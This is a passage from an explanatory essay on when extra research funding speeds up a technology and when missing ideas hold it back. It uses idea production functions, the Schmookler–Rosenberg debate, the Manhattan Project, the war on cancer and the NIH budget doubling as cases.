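# When more funding speeds up a technology, and when it is missing ideas that hold it back

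## What it means for progress to be limited by inputs or by ideas

Governments, companies and charities sometimes raise a research field's budget much faster than its previous trend because they want a weapon, a cure or a machine sooner. Such a rise is a funding surge. Some surges have brought the goal forward by years, while others have paid for a great deal of work and left the goal about as far away as before. The outcome depends partly on whether the field lacked the money to try workable ideas or lacked the ideas themselves.

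Suppose researchers in a field would reach a goal in ten years on their present budget, and that budget rose tenfold tomorrow and stayed there. The extra money would buy more inputs, meaning anything researchers use that money can buy more of, such as computing power ("compute"), data, equipment and trained people. The field is input-limited if the additional inputs would bring the goal markedly closer, to within two or three years, say. It is idea-limited if the goal would still be eight or nine years off because the researchers need a concept or method that nobody has found yet.

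Input-limited and idea-limited are two ends of a scale, and most fields probably fall somewhere between them. Even a field that lacks an idea it needs gains a little from more money, because the more people work on the problem, the more likely one of them is to find it. The label also depends on the goal. A laboratory might know how to make an existing drug cheaper, given better equipment, but not know how to cure the disease that the drug only slows. Nobody can observe how the same field would have progressed with a different budget, so any claim that a field is input-limited or idea-limited rests on a model, a comparison with other fields, or a guess.

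### The idea production function

The usual model is an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the research effort and the level already reached. A common form, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research, is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · S^λ

A is the technology's level, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure A in units that make each new idea improve it by a constant percentage, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip. S is research effort, the combined quantity of researchers and research equipment. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing research spending by the wage of a college-educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The constant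 θ (theta) is a scale factor, so a given effort produces faster progress in a field with a higher θ.

The two exponents matter most. λ (lambda) is the duplication penalty. When λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because teams repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. φ (phi) is the difficulty parameter, which describes how past progress affects further progress.

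Multiplying S by ten multiplies the speed of progress by 10^λ at every level of A, so the time to reach a fixed goal falls by the same factor, whatever the value of φ. With λ = 0.5, the factor is the square root of ten, and a ten-year task takes about 3.2 years.

| λ | Speed-up from tenfold effort | A ten-year task takes | Total cost, in old annual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 years | 10 |
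| 0.75 | 5.6 | 1.8 years | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 32 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 5.6 years | 56 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 7.9 years | 79 |

The last column shows the total cost. The task would have cost ten annual budgets at the old pace, so at λ = 0.5 the sponsor pays about three times as much to finish almost seven years early. That may be worthwhile for a wartime government, but it may not be for a charity with other diseases to fund.

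Economists do not agree on the value of λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which suggests a λ well below 1. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 for their main results and tried 0.75 as a check, partly because they saw no consensus on the right number. They note that one economist had considered a value above 1, reasoning that researchers help one another. They also say that duplication and the hiring of less talented people could well reduce returns if a country tried to double its research within a year, and should do so less if the increase came gradually. A funding surge is sudden, so its λ is likely to be lower than an estimate from decades of slow growth would suggest.

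φ comes in when the goal is continued growth and has no fixed end point. At φ = 1, a constant research effort yields constant percentage growth for ever, and many theories of economic growth assume as much. Below 1, a constant growth rate needs ever more effort. With φ = 0 and λ = 0.5, for example, each successive doubling of A takes four times the effort of the one before if it is to arrive in the same time. Bloom and colleagues found this kind of pattern, a fall in research productivity (proportional progress per unit of research effort), almost everywhere they looked.

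When φ is below 1, the effect of a funding surge also appears to wear off. With the same two values, a tenfold increase in effort first raises the growth rate to 3.2 times its old level. The rate then falls, returning to its old level once A has grown to 3.2 times its value at the time of the increase. Someone watching only the growth rate might conclude that the field had run out of ideas, but progress would still be 3.2 times as fast as it would have been at that level of A on the old budget.

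In the equation, extra effort always produces some extra progress, so it cannot directly represent a field that is stuck until someone has a missing idea. One can imitate a missing idea by setting λ close to zero, as in the bottom row of the table, or by making θ tiny until someone has the idea and large afterwards. But nobody can tell from past data when θ will jump. Economists also usually measure inputs as dollars or headcount and outputs as patents or productivity growth, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out, and none of these measures shows whether one particular goal has come closer.

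### When money buys only one of the inputs

Using a single S is also a simplification, because a surge rarely multiplies every input at once. A laboratory can rent ten times the compute within months, if the chips exist, but it can't hire ten times as many experienced researchers that quickly, because training them takes years.

To deal with this, economists split effort into its parts and ask how easily one replaces another. Let K be compute and L the labour of researchers. With equal weights on the two, the constant-elasticity function that Whitfill and Wu use becomes

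S = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the function takes the simpler form S = K^½ · L^½.

If compute rises tenfold and the number of researchers stays the same, effort rises by a factor of about 4.3 when σ = 2, 3.2 when σ = 1 and 1.8 when σ = 0.5. With λ = 0.5 in the idea production function, the ten-year task would then take about 4.8, 5.6 and 7.4 years respectively. When σ = 0.5, even infinite compute would only double effort, and the task would still take about seven years.

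The ceiling depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 5. So a low σ limits progress most when the input that money can't quickly buy also has a large weight.

The realistic value of σ depends on how well research time and compute can substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu give arguments for both high and low values in AI research. More thinking can replace some experiments, because people can design experiments better or run them at a smaller scale. But researchers eventually have to test their ideas, and thinking can't replace the compute those tests use. Of their two estimates of σ for leading AI laboratories, one is above 1 and the other is below.

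### Four reasons why money may fail to speed progress

Extra funding can disappoint whenever an input is in short supply, and the ceiling is one example of this. The budget rises tenfold, but the number of people who can do the work, or the supply of some rare material, hardly changes. Much of the money then goes into higher prices. If the extra spending doubles the price of everything the field uses, a tenfold budget buys only five times as much effort, and at λ = 0.5 the ten-year task takes 4.5 years instead of 3.2.

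λ describes the effect of duplicated research. When ten laboratories pursue the same promising result, the field pays ten times for work it needed once, or perhaps twice, since a repeat confirms the result.

Some steps take a fixed amount of time. A trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years on any budget, and a crop grows one season at a time. Sponsors can run several trials at once, which helps if they don't know which treatment to test, but doing so doesn't shorten any of the trials.

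Progress can also be held back by a missing idea. *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History* (Mokyr, 1997) gives an example from medicine. For centuries, European physicians believed that disease came from an imbalance between four bodily fluids, and they treated fevers mainly by bleeding and purging. A patron who multiplied spending on fevers in 1700 would presumably have bought more of these treatments, but could not have bought the knowledge that microbes cause infections, because no one had it.

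A surge in funding is hard to judge because a shortage, duplication or a fixed step can leave the same record as a missing idea. Suppose that spending rose tenfold and a goal that would have taken ten years took 7.4. Scarce researchers could explain this, with σ and λ both at 0.5 as above. Heavy duplication alone could explain it, with λ at about 0.13. So could a fixed step of 7.1 years, if tenfold spending cut the other 2.9 years of work to 0.3. So could a missing idea that happened to turn up after 7.1 years, if the remaining work then went quickly. In all four cases, research productivity, measured as progress divided by effort, would have fallen by a factor of about seven.

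In theory, a missing idea behaves like a fixed step whose length nobody knows beforehand, which makes it hard to plan around. A sponsor can schedule a five-year trial, pay to train specialists who can be expected in six or eight years, and reduce duplication by spreading the money over a longer period or more varied projects. A missing idea can't be scheduled this way, and the sponsor may not even know that one is missing, because the researchers may sincerely believe that they already have it and need only a larger machine.

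The way economists measure research effort can make a shortage of people look like a decline in the yield of ideas. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the general wage of educated workers, which accounts for the hiring of less able, lower-paid people. But if a surge in funding drives up the pay of a few hundred irreplaceable specialists, measured effort rises even though no additional research takes place.

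### Schmookler and Rosenberg

Economists have long argued over a version of this problem, asking whether demand or the state of knowledge does more to determine what people invent.

Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, argued that invention responds to demand. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, compared more than a century of American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. He found little sign that waves of invention caused the waves of investment. Patents turned at the same time as investment or a little later, and in four of the five cycles the patent wave was closer in length to the investment wave alongside it than to the next one. In the remaining cycle it matched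 both equally well. He argued that when road transport became the better business, investors and inventors moved to more profitable fields. In the four industries he examined (railroads, farming, paper making and petroleum refining), he saw no obvious case for scientific discoveries as the trigger of important inventions, though he allowed that science sometimes played a "permissive role", particularly in refining and paper making.

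Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, extended the argument across industries. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, summarises Schmookler's view as being that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible and follows profit. In a sample of up to 23 industries, patents on new equipment rose in proportion to investment by the industries that would use it, and this investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation between industries. If that is right, most fields are input-limited most of the time, because inventors will supply an invention where there is money for it.

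In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), the economist and historian of technology Nathan Rosenberg disputed Schmookler's premise, which he read as the claim that, given the state of science, every industry could have as many inventions as it would pay for, at the same price. Rosenberg answered that the sciences develop unevenly, so inventions are far easier to come by in some industries than in others. In the opening of the essay's 1976 reprint, he granted that the vast research spending after the Second World War had made it obvious that invention could respond to a need with enough financial support, and he named agriculture as a conspicuous success. But he argued that the response depends on what people already know. He therefore thought economists had to study failures, because a count of successful inventions leaves out the ones that buyers wanted but inventors could not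 produce.

Mokyr's history of medicine describes such a failure. He assumes that the wish to be free of pain and disease was more or less constant through history. Yet in 1850, after a century of enormous change in energy, materials and transport, people could avoid or cure disease little better than in Roman times. The few successes stayed isolated. Physicians found that cinchona bark cured malaria, then gave it for other fevers, where it was useless. Edward Jenner discovered vaccination against smallpox in 1798, but almost a century passed before the same method worked against another disease. Mokyr argues that a society can choose only among the techniques its existing knowledge makes feasible, however much it wants others. He shows that strong demand without knowledge produced very little, but wanting a cure is different from paying for research, and physicians in 1700 had nothing like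 a modern research budget. He can't show what they would have achieved with one. Some of the money might have gone on microscopes, which could have helped supply the missing knowledge.

Scherer tested Schmookler's claim on a larger set of patents, from 443 American corporations, sorted into 245 manufacturing industries. He also found a link between demand and patenting, but a weaker one. Investment accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in equipment patents, while demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in materials patents. In the logarithmic version of his analysis, an industry with twice the investment had about 1.6 times the equipment patents. He also found that differences in technological opportunity had a significant effect on which industries the inventions came from, which he regarded as consistent with Schmookler's theory.

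Schmookler and Rosenberg disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Schmookler wrote that the state of knowledge at any moment determines which inventions are conceivable, and Rosenberg accepted that money influences which of those inventors pursue. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about what to count. An industry's patents are a total over thousands of projects, and when one project stalls for want of an idea, its inventors can move to another and patent that. The total can therefore rise with funding even if some of the most desired inventions never arrive. A funding surge with a single goal can't succeed this way. If money for a cancer cure produces better painkillers instead, it has missed its goal even if the number of patents rises. On the tenfold question, Rosenberg therefore seems closer to right, while Schmookler's evidence is a good reason to expect that a surge will produce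 something.

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the main influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg reviewed these studies critically in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. According to AcaWiki's summary, they feared that a policy based only on demand would unfairly take money away from basic research, where a missing idea would most likely come from.

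Patent totals can't show whether money could have achieved a particular goal, so the evidence has to come from individual surges in funding: the atomic bomb, cancer research, the US biomedical budget, computer chips, search by machine, self-driving cars, fusion and frontier AI. For each, the questions are what the money could buy, whether results improved and after what delay, and what the sponsors could not buy at any price.

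## Two crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and the war on cancer

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the usual example of money and urgency producing a technology years early. The usual counter-example is the "war on cancer", which the United States began with the National Cancer Act of 1971. Its supporters had the Manhattan Project in mind, and President Richard Nixon called that year for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" (quoted in Aberlin, *Shooting for the Moon*). The Manhattan Project produced a bomb within about three years. Many cancer campaigners expected a cure within ten years, but after more than fifty there is still no general cure.

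### What physicists knew in 1942

In 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium atom can split in two when a neutron hits it. The split releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms and so start a chain reaction. By 1940 the main facts were in the scientific journals. Nobody had yet produced a chain reaction, but physicists could see that one was possible and name several ways to try for it. They knew much less about the details. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the Manhattan Project's official historian, the physicist Henry Smyth, who called the subject at that time "an art, rather than a science".

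In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material one bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be ten pounds or a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

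Nobody had a way to make enough material for a bomb either. Uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it has to rely on a tiny difference in mass. The alternative was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg discovered in 1941. Producing enough of it would take a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one.

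So in 1942 physicists understood the principle but lacked data, factories and materials. British scientists made important theoretical contributions early in the war, but according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), the country could not afford a full bomb programme while it was fighting for survival. Britain had much the same ideas as the United States but far less money, and it did not build its own bomb during the war. This suggests that the work was input-limited, although the comparison is imperfect because British scientists later joined the American project.

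### Building every route at once

In December 1941 the chemist James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, told the scientists in charge of uranium research that the government now wanted an all-out effort and that only the bomb's military value could justify it. At about the same time his colleague Vannevar Bush estimated that a stage of the work that included pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, but the estimates soon rose.

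By May 1942 the project's leaders were comparing three ways of separating uranium and one way of making plutonium, in a reactor then called a pile. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The electromagnetic method bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that on 23 May the project's committee recommended pushing all four methods as fast as possible. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, counts five, probably because he treats two types of pile separately, and gives an expected cost of about $100 million for each.

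Conant had argued to Bush that spring that all the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could easily make one six months or a year slower than another. Dropping two or three at that point might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves agreed when he arrived. If one method was good and another promising, he wanted to build both, because time mattered more than money.

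In November 1942 the leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods to full scale without pilot plants. The day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building piles, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office. The project eventually spent about $2 billion, roughly four times what five routes at $100 million each would have cost, and at its peak in 1944 it employed well over 100,000 people.

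Much of that money went on plants that would have been unnecessary had planners known more, but experts at the time could not tell which ones. In December 1941 the leaders ranked gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge highest, according to Scherer. The centrifuge could not be made to work in the time available, though poorer countries later came to prefer it. In late 1942 a review committee recommended building only a small electromagnetic plant because it doubted that the method could produce a militarily useful amount. Conant disagreed, and the large electromagnetic plant became the last stage in making the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

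The leaders had also rejected a method called thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing for the Navy. In June 1944, with the other separation plants far behind schedule, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it for a slight initial enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's experimental plant. None of the three separation methods had delivered enough by itself, and by the spring of 1945 the project was feeding uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle argues that earlier writers missed this combination because they described the methods as competitors from which the managers would pick a winner.

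### When it pays to run several routes

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, used the bomb project to argue against choosing a single design too early. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, favoured parallel projects when the advance was large, nobody knew which design would work best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He published a fuller version in 1961, using the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) works through.

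Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't.

| Strategy | Chance of a good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
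|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 |
| Two at once | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best of the parallel strategies. Scherer added the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, tests it, and starts another only if the first is poor. Nelson had not considered this strategy, which is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest.

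Scherer had worked out the general trade-off decades earlier. In the model of Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, each of N routes has the same chance of failure, q, and the routes succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is then

P = 1 − q^N

If five independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. The first route adds 30 percentage points and the fifth only about 7.

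Suppose each route costs $100 million and takes a year. Running all five at once costs $500 million and takes one year. Running two first, and the other three only if both fail, costs $347 million and takes about 1.5 years on average. Running them one at a time costs $277 million and takes about 2.8 years on average. Cutting the average time from 2.8 years to 1.5 costs an extra $70 million, and cutting it to one year costs another $153 million. Scherer showed that, under a wide range of assumptions, each further saving of time costs more than the last. He concluded that a sponsor should run more routes at once when success is worth more per year, and fewer when researchers can learn from one attempt before starting the next.

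A wartime government that feared a German bomb had good reason to pay for speed. The case for speed against cancer was also strong, because the disease kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. But Scherer's model assumes that researchers can already list the routes and that each has a real chance of working. Suppose that all five routes depend on the same piece of unknown biology, and that the chance of discovering it in time is 10 per cent. If each route has its 30 per cent chance only after that discovery, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 83 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Doubling the number of routes to ten raises it only to 9.7 per cent.

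The bomb project's routes also shared some risks. If the critical mass (the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction) had been at the top of the Chicago range, every route would have been in trouble. Otherwise the routes mostly had separate problems, with barriers, magnets or reactors, so a failure in one was little evidence about the others.

### The implosion crisis

The Manhattan Project ran into a problem that looked more like a missing idea. Los Alamos had planned to set off the bomb by firing one piece of uranium or plutonium into another down a gun barrel. Oppenheimer also had a small group work on a back-up design called implosion, in which ordinary explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until the chain reaction starts. Most of the laboratory worked on the plutonium gun, since a gun that worked with plutonium would need only small changes to work with uranium.

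In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Earlier samples had come in tiny quantities from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. Atoms in the reactor plutonium split spontaneously five times as often, so in a gun-type bomb the chain reaction would begin before the two pieces met and the bomb would fizzle. By July the leaders accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. The measurement required a sample made in a reactor, so it resembled the fixed steps that more money cannot shorten much. The project now had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and too little uranium for a gun-type one.

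Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The new problem was largely one of hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move, which many of the nuclear physicists knew less well. The plutonium had to collapse with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved and some of the scientists doubted was possible. Teams worked simultaneously on the motion of the collapsing metal, the shaped explosives ("lenses") around it, a device to release neutrons at the right instant, and the electronics to fire the detonators together. They usually tried several methods at once on each question. Oppenheimer froze the design around the end of February 1945. The test on 16 July produced an explosion equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and the United States dropped a bomb of the same design on Nagasaki on 9 August.

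I think this supports the claim that a surge of money can speed up work on an existing idea, which is weaker than the claim that enough money can buy a missing one. Physicists had already discussed implosion at a seminar in July 1942, and the mathematician John von Neumann had made important suggestions about it in the autumn of 1943. The remaining problems were very hard, but they belonged to a neighbouring science that already existed. The surge had gathered the people and equipment to work on all of them at once, and had kept the back-up group going when implosion looked unnecessary.

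Edward Teller pressed for a hydrogen bomb throughout the war, but Oppenheimer judged it too radical to be ready in time and left it to a small group. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States first tested a full-scale device in 1952. The delay is only weak evidence that more money would not have helped, since the wartime laboratory spent little on the problem.

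### A moon shot for cancer

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had campaigned for medical research for decades, led the push for the cancer programme. In December 1969, five months after the first Moon landing, her allies told Nixon in full-page newspaper advertisements that he could cure cancer. A resolution before Congress in 1970 called for conquering cancer by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence.

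Doctors had begun to cure many children with leukaemia and many patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, by combining several drugs. The campaigners therefore had some reason to hope that more drugs and more trials might do the same for other cancers. Ned Sharpless, a later director of the National Cancer Institute, the federal agency that funds much American cancer research, has said that many of those involved expected a cure in five to ten years. He thinks the success of antibiotics against infection encouraged them. But antibiotics came after decades of work on bacteria, and in 1971 nobody understood cancer nearly as well.

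Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, made this objection at the time. An essay on Bunk, a website about American history, quotes him comparing the plan to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Craig Thompson, as head of the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, later made the same point about both the 1971 programme and the cancer "moonshot" of 2016. He said NASA had all the physics it needed before it planned the Apollo missions, so it could treat the landing as an engineering job.

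Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. According to the Lasker Foundation, it provided $1.59 billion over three years, an average of $530 million a year. That was a little more than twice the National Cancer Institute's 1971 budget of roughly $230 million. This was a large rise for a research agency, but the bomb project had grown from a few small university contracts to $2 billion.

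In the idea production function, with a duplication penalty of 0.5, multiplying effort by 2.3 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5. Five years on the new budget would have achieved about as much as seven and a half years on the old one. Even if the field had lacked only money, a cure by 1976 was realistic only if researchers had already been within about eight years of one at the old pace.

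### Death rates since 1971

The cancer death rate in the United States kept rising for about twenty years after the act and peaked in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen 34 per cent from that peak, and the American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that this decline meant 4.8 million fewer deaths. The society still projects 626,140 cancer deaths in 2026.

Supporters of the programme often cite survival instead. About half of patients in the mid-1970s lived at least five years after diagnosis, and seven in ten do now. Rebecca Siegel, who led the society's latest statistical report, called this a "stunning victory" and credited it mainly to decades of research, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But five-year survival can mislead in a way that death rates don't. If a scan finds a tumour three years earlier, the patient's five years start three years earlier, and she may count as a survivor without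 living any longer.

Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) at the National Cancer Institute used statistical models to estimate how many deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer Americans avoided between 1975 and 2020, and what prevented them. Prevention and screening accounted for 4.75 million of the avoided deaths, or eight in ten, according to the institute's announcement, *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024). Less smoking accounted for 3.45 million of those, all from lung cancer.

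These figures leave about 1.2 million averted deaths, or one in five, to better treatment. Treatment's share rises to roughly 45 per cent of the 2.4 million or so deaths averted in the four cancers other than lung cancer. It accounts for most of the gain in breast cancer, while screening accounts for 56 per cent of the gain in prostate cancer. The choice of cancers probably also understates the contribution of treatment, because it leaves out childhood leukaemia, testicular cancer and the lymphomas, where drugs have made a very large difference and doctors have no useful screening test. All these estimates depend on models, since nobody can count the people who would have died under different conditions.

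Less smoking prevented 3.45 million deaths. This weakens the claim that the cancer act's research money produced the fall in deaths, because scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s and the US Surgeon General had warned the public in 1964, seven years before the act. It also weakens the claim that a missing idea was the whole problem, because the most valuable idea for reducing cancer deaths was already available in 1971. Spiegelman was right about a cure, but the country could have reduced deaths faster by acting on what it already knew.

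Treatment has probably become more important recently. Before 2014, according to Goddard and colleagues, lung cancer treatment largely eased symptoms without doing much to extend life. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* reports that the death rate from lung cancer among American men fell by 2.3 per cent a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.4 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024. Newer drugs reached patients during the second period and may explain the faster decline, but earlier declines in smoking were also still reducing deaths, and the two rates alone can't separate the causes.

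Cancer death rates fell in other rich countries too. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports an age-adjusted fall of 27.3 per cent across high-income countries. This doesn't show that the American money achieved little, because people in other countries also gave up smoking, and their doctors could use drugs and findings that American research had paid for. These countries therefore can't serve as a comparison group that went without the programme, and no better one exists.

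### What the research money bought

The act's supporters have a stronger case in basic biology. Within five years of the signing, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop discovered that normal cells carry genes that can cause cancer when they go wrong. They found that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken tumour virus closely matched a gene in healthy birds. Such genes, now called oncogenes, gave researchers specific faults to look for and, later, targets for drugs. Thompson remarks that nobody in 1971 would have expected this discovery within ten years.

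Patients waited much longer. About a quarter of a century passed between the discovery of oncogenes in normal cells and the first drugs to make much use of it. Trastuzumab, for breast cancers that make too much of one oncogene's protein, won American approval in 1998, and imatinib, which blocks the faulty protein that drives one form of leukaemia, won it in 2001. Drugs that remove natural restraints on the immune system's attack on tumours followed from 2011. The Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026) reports that survival for melanoma that has spread rose from 16 to 35 per cent over 25 years, and quotes a scientist who credits these drugs. The institute has funded that line of research for decades, so it has an interest in the claim, but few people dispute that the drugs work.

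Given these successes, it is hard to argue that the cancer money simply failed. The programme missed its goal by decades, as Spiegelman's comparison implied it would, but it also helped pay for the kind of knowledge he said was missing, some of which now saves lives. It is unknown how much the extra money sped up the discoveries. Varmus and Bishop might have made theirs on a smaller national budget, and the institute was already funding cancer research before 1971. More money also could not instantly produce more trained biomedical researchers.

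Almost anyone who judged the war on cancer early would have been misled. In 1981 the death rate was rising, and a discovery about chicken genes had not yet led to a treatment. In 1991 the death rate was at its peak. Findings from basic research had to go through drug development and clinical trials before they could help patients, and each of those steps takes years on any budget.

Knowing more biology hasn't made forecasts of a cure much more reliable. In 2015 Gary Gilliland, then head of the Fred Hutchinson cancer centre in Seattle, said doctors could plausibly have curative therapies for most or all cancers within ten years (Fred Hutch, *Nixon's War on Cancer*, 2016). Those ten years have passed, and most advanced cancers still have no cure.

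Some of the remaining cancer deaths have little to do with missing ideas. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year, and The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress* cites an estimate that 132,000 of them would survive if everyone had the advantages of college graduates, including prevention, screening and treatment. On that estimate, spending on ordinary care could prevent roughly a fifth of cancer deaths with existing methods. For many of the others, doctors still need treatments that nobody has invented.

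## The doubling of the NIH budget and the supply of researchers

The National Cancer Institute is one of the 27 institutes and centres of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003 the US government raised the whole agency's budget from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion. The doubling shows what happens when money grows much faster than the number of trained people who can use it, a problem that the cancer programme of the 1970s probably also had. The effect of the extra money can't be judged by progress towards a single goal, because the NIH works on every disease.

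### Five years of growth, then a stop

A bipartisan coalition in Congress had wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the results because Congress was considering a similar increase for other sciences. After general inflation, the NIH budget grew by 76 per cent in those five years, compared with 40 per cent over the previous ten. Growth then slowed to 3 per cent in 2004 and to zero by 2006. By 2007 rising research costs had cut the budget's real value by about 11 per cent.

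The NIH spends most of its grant money on R01 grants, each of which pays for one scientist's project and team. The table shows what happened to R01 applications for new projects.

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award | Winners who succeeded at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 | 55% |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 | 51% |
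| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 | 32% |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 | 28% |

Between 1998 and 2003, as the NIH budget doubled, the number of its research grants rose by 37 per cent and their average size by 38 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. Scientists responded by applying more often, so the success rate stayed at about a quarter.

When the growth stopped, applications kept rising while awards fell by a fifth. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model. A strong scientist who is almost sure of a grant applies once. If the NIH cuts the number of awards, she is no longer sure, so she sends a second proposal as insurance. Scientists then spend more time writing proposals and have less time to review their colleagues' proposals. Rewriting a rejected proposal can also delay a project by perhaps a year.

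Scientists who had never held a major NIH grant did worst. They won 1,545 R01-type awards in 1998, 1,720 in 2003 and only 1,384 in 2006, when the budget was almost twice as large as in 1998. Their success rate fell from 22.7 per cent in 1998 to 14.7 per cent in 2006. The rate for scientists with earlier grants also fell, but it was still 23.6 per cent in 2006.

The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for this, since the age had been rising for decades, but they criticise the NIH for not using the new money to improve young researchers' prospects. The money mostly brought in more postdocs, who have a doctorate and work on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs went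 on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s to do so.

*Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023) calls the effects of the doubling mixed at best. Annual budgets pressured the NIH to spend the money quickly, and universities hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on winning further grants.

The doubling's effect on science is harder to determine. Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that it sped up discovery, though most biomedical scientists believed it had. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific papers, but nobody knows how many papers American scientists would have published without the doubling. An earlier study compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between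 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning raised their output only slightly. However, a count of papers ignores their quality, and some of the scientists who missed out may have found money elsewhere.

### When the money becomes higher pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, gave a reason to expect a funding surge to produce less research than its size suggests. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers changes slowly. When the government spends more, employers compete for much the same people, so some of the money goes into higher salaries.

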